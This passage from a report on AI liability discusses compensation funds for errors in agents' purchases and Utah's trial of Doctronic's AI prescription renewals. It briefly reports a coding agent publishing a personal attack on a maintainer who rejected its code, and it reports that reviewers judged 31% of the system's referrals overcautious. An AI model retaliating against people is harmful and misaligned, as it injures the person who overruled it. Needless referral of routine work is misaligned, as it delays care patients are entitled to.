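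A fund would suit routine losses from agents' purchases. If one purchase in 1,000 goes wrong and costs the customer $40, a levy of four cents a purchase would cover the losses, though not the fund's running costs. A table could list the errors that qualify, such as a purchase above the customer's limit or a second order for the same item, and the payment record would show whether one had occurred. A fund would be much worse at compensating people for false accusations, because deciding how much compensation is due would require something close to a trial. *Acting with AI* describes a case in which a coding agent published a personal attack on a software maintainer who had rejected its contribution.

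Tran asks why the public should pay for risks that private companies create, when AI does not clearly provide a public good as vaccines do. A levy on the companies would make them pay instead for harms within one country. For harms that cross borders, countries would also have to agree on who pays and how much, which Tran considers difficult while they compete over AI.

A fund could also make companies less careful, though the size of this risk is uncertain. Some American states limited lawsuits between drivers and had each driver's own insurer pay for injuries instead. Cohen and Dehejia (2004) estimated in *The Effect of Automobile Insurance and Accident Liability Laws on Traffic Fatalities* that these limits raised traffic deaths by about 10%, while David Loughran found no effect in an earlier RAND study. A fund can reduce the risk by charging each company in proportion to the losses its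 own agents cause.

### Utah's AI prescriptions

Since January 2026, Utah has let an AI system made by Doctronic renew prescriptions, in a trial that combines a permit, staged review by doctors and malpractice insurance. A patient pays $4, confirms that she lives in Utah and answers questions about her health and the medicine. The system may renew 192 drugs, including blood thinners and treatments for high blood pressure and depression, but no controlled substances.

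The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026) contains the terms for a trial of Doctronic's prescription renewal system. Doctors review the first 250 cases before the prescription reaches a pharmacy and the next 1,000 afterwards. They then check 5% to 10% of renewals each month. According to Nonalgorithmic's *Who renews your prescription?* (2026), these thresholds apply separately to each group of medicines. The system must pass complex cases to a doctor, and pharmacists can do the same with any renewal. Doctronic has to send the state monthly figures on approvals, refusals, complaints and how often doctors agree with the system. The state can end the trial at any time, for any reason.

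Utah waived its licensing rules for Doctronic's prescription-renewal system but kept patients' right to sue. It also agreed not to discipline doctors merely for being named as the prescriber on the system's renewals, so responsibility for the output shifts from the doctor to the company. Doctronic said it had bought malpractice insurance that covers the system, which gives an injured patient a better chance of being paid. The patient would still have to prove her case, unlike someone hit by an automated car in Britain.

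In the first five months of Utah's pilot, Doctronic's AI system recommended renewing the prescription in 72% of cases, and reviewing doctors agreed with 91% of those recommendations, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah*. At least one of two doctors agreed with 97% of them, according to the review quoted in Marginal Revolution's *Doc in a Box* (2026). The system referred the other 28% of cases to a doctor, and reviewers considered 31% of those referrals overcautious. About three months in, the state had received no reports of serious safety incidents, according to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*. Doctronic's own analyses rated the disagreements as minor-to-moderate risk at most. The state did not yet have robust evidence of benefits. According to slides from the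 State of Utah, doctors agreed with the system about as often as with each other, and the state has since removed one drug from the pilot's list and begun an independent evaluation.

Utah's medical licensing board asked the state in April to suspend Doctronic's AI prescribing immediately, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Utah Medical Licensing Board urges state to shut down Doctronic AI prescribing*, and the state refused. ACP, which represents American internists, objects that agreement rates alone do not prove safety, and that a doctor handling a renewal can notice that a patient is getting worse. Both points are right, because two doctors and a computer can all approve a renewal that an examination would have stopped.

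The system has also completed too few renewals to rule out rare harm. Nonalgorithmic reports that it completed fewer than 600 of the 2,317 requests it received from January to September. Even if 600 renewals had caused no serious harm, the true rate could still be as high as one in 200. Sampling will not reveal much more at about 65 renewals a month. A 10% sample would cover six or seven, and if 3% of renewals were wrong, doctors would find an error about every five months. Until the volume grows, Doctronic could afford to have doctors review every renewal.

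Doctronic must report only the harm it learns about, and a patient who ends up in hospital may never tell the company. The state could instead compare hospital visits between patients who used the system and similar patients who renewed through a doctor, ideally after assigning willing patients at random. ASCO AI in Oncology's *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions* (2026) reports that the state added further trials in October, including one that lets AI issue initial prescriptions for acne. The results for renewals are weak evidence that this new trial is safe, because a doctor has already chosen the treatment being renewed.
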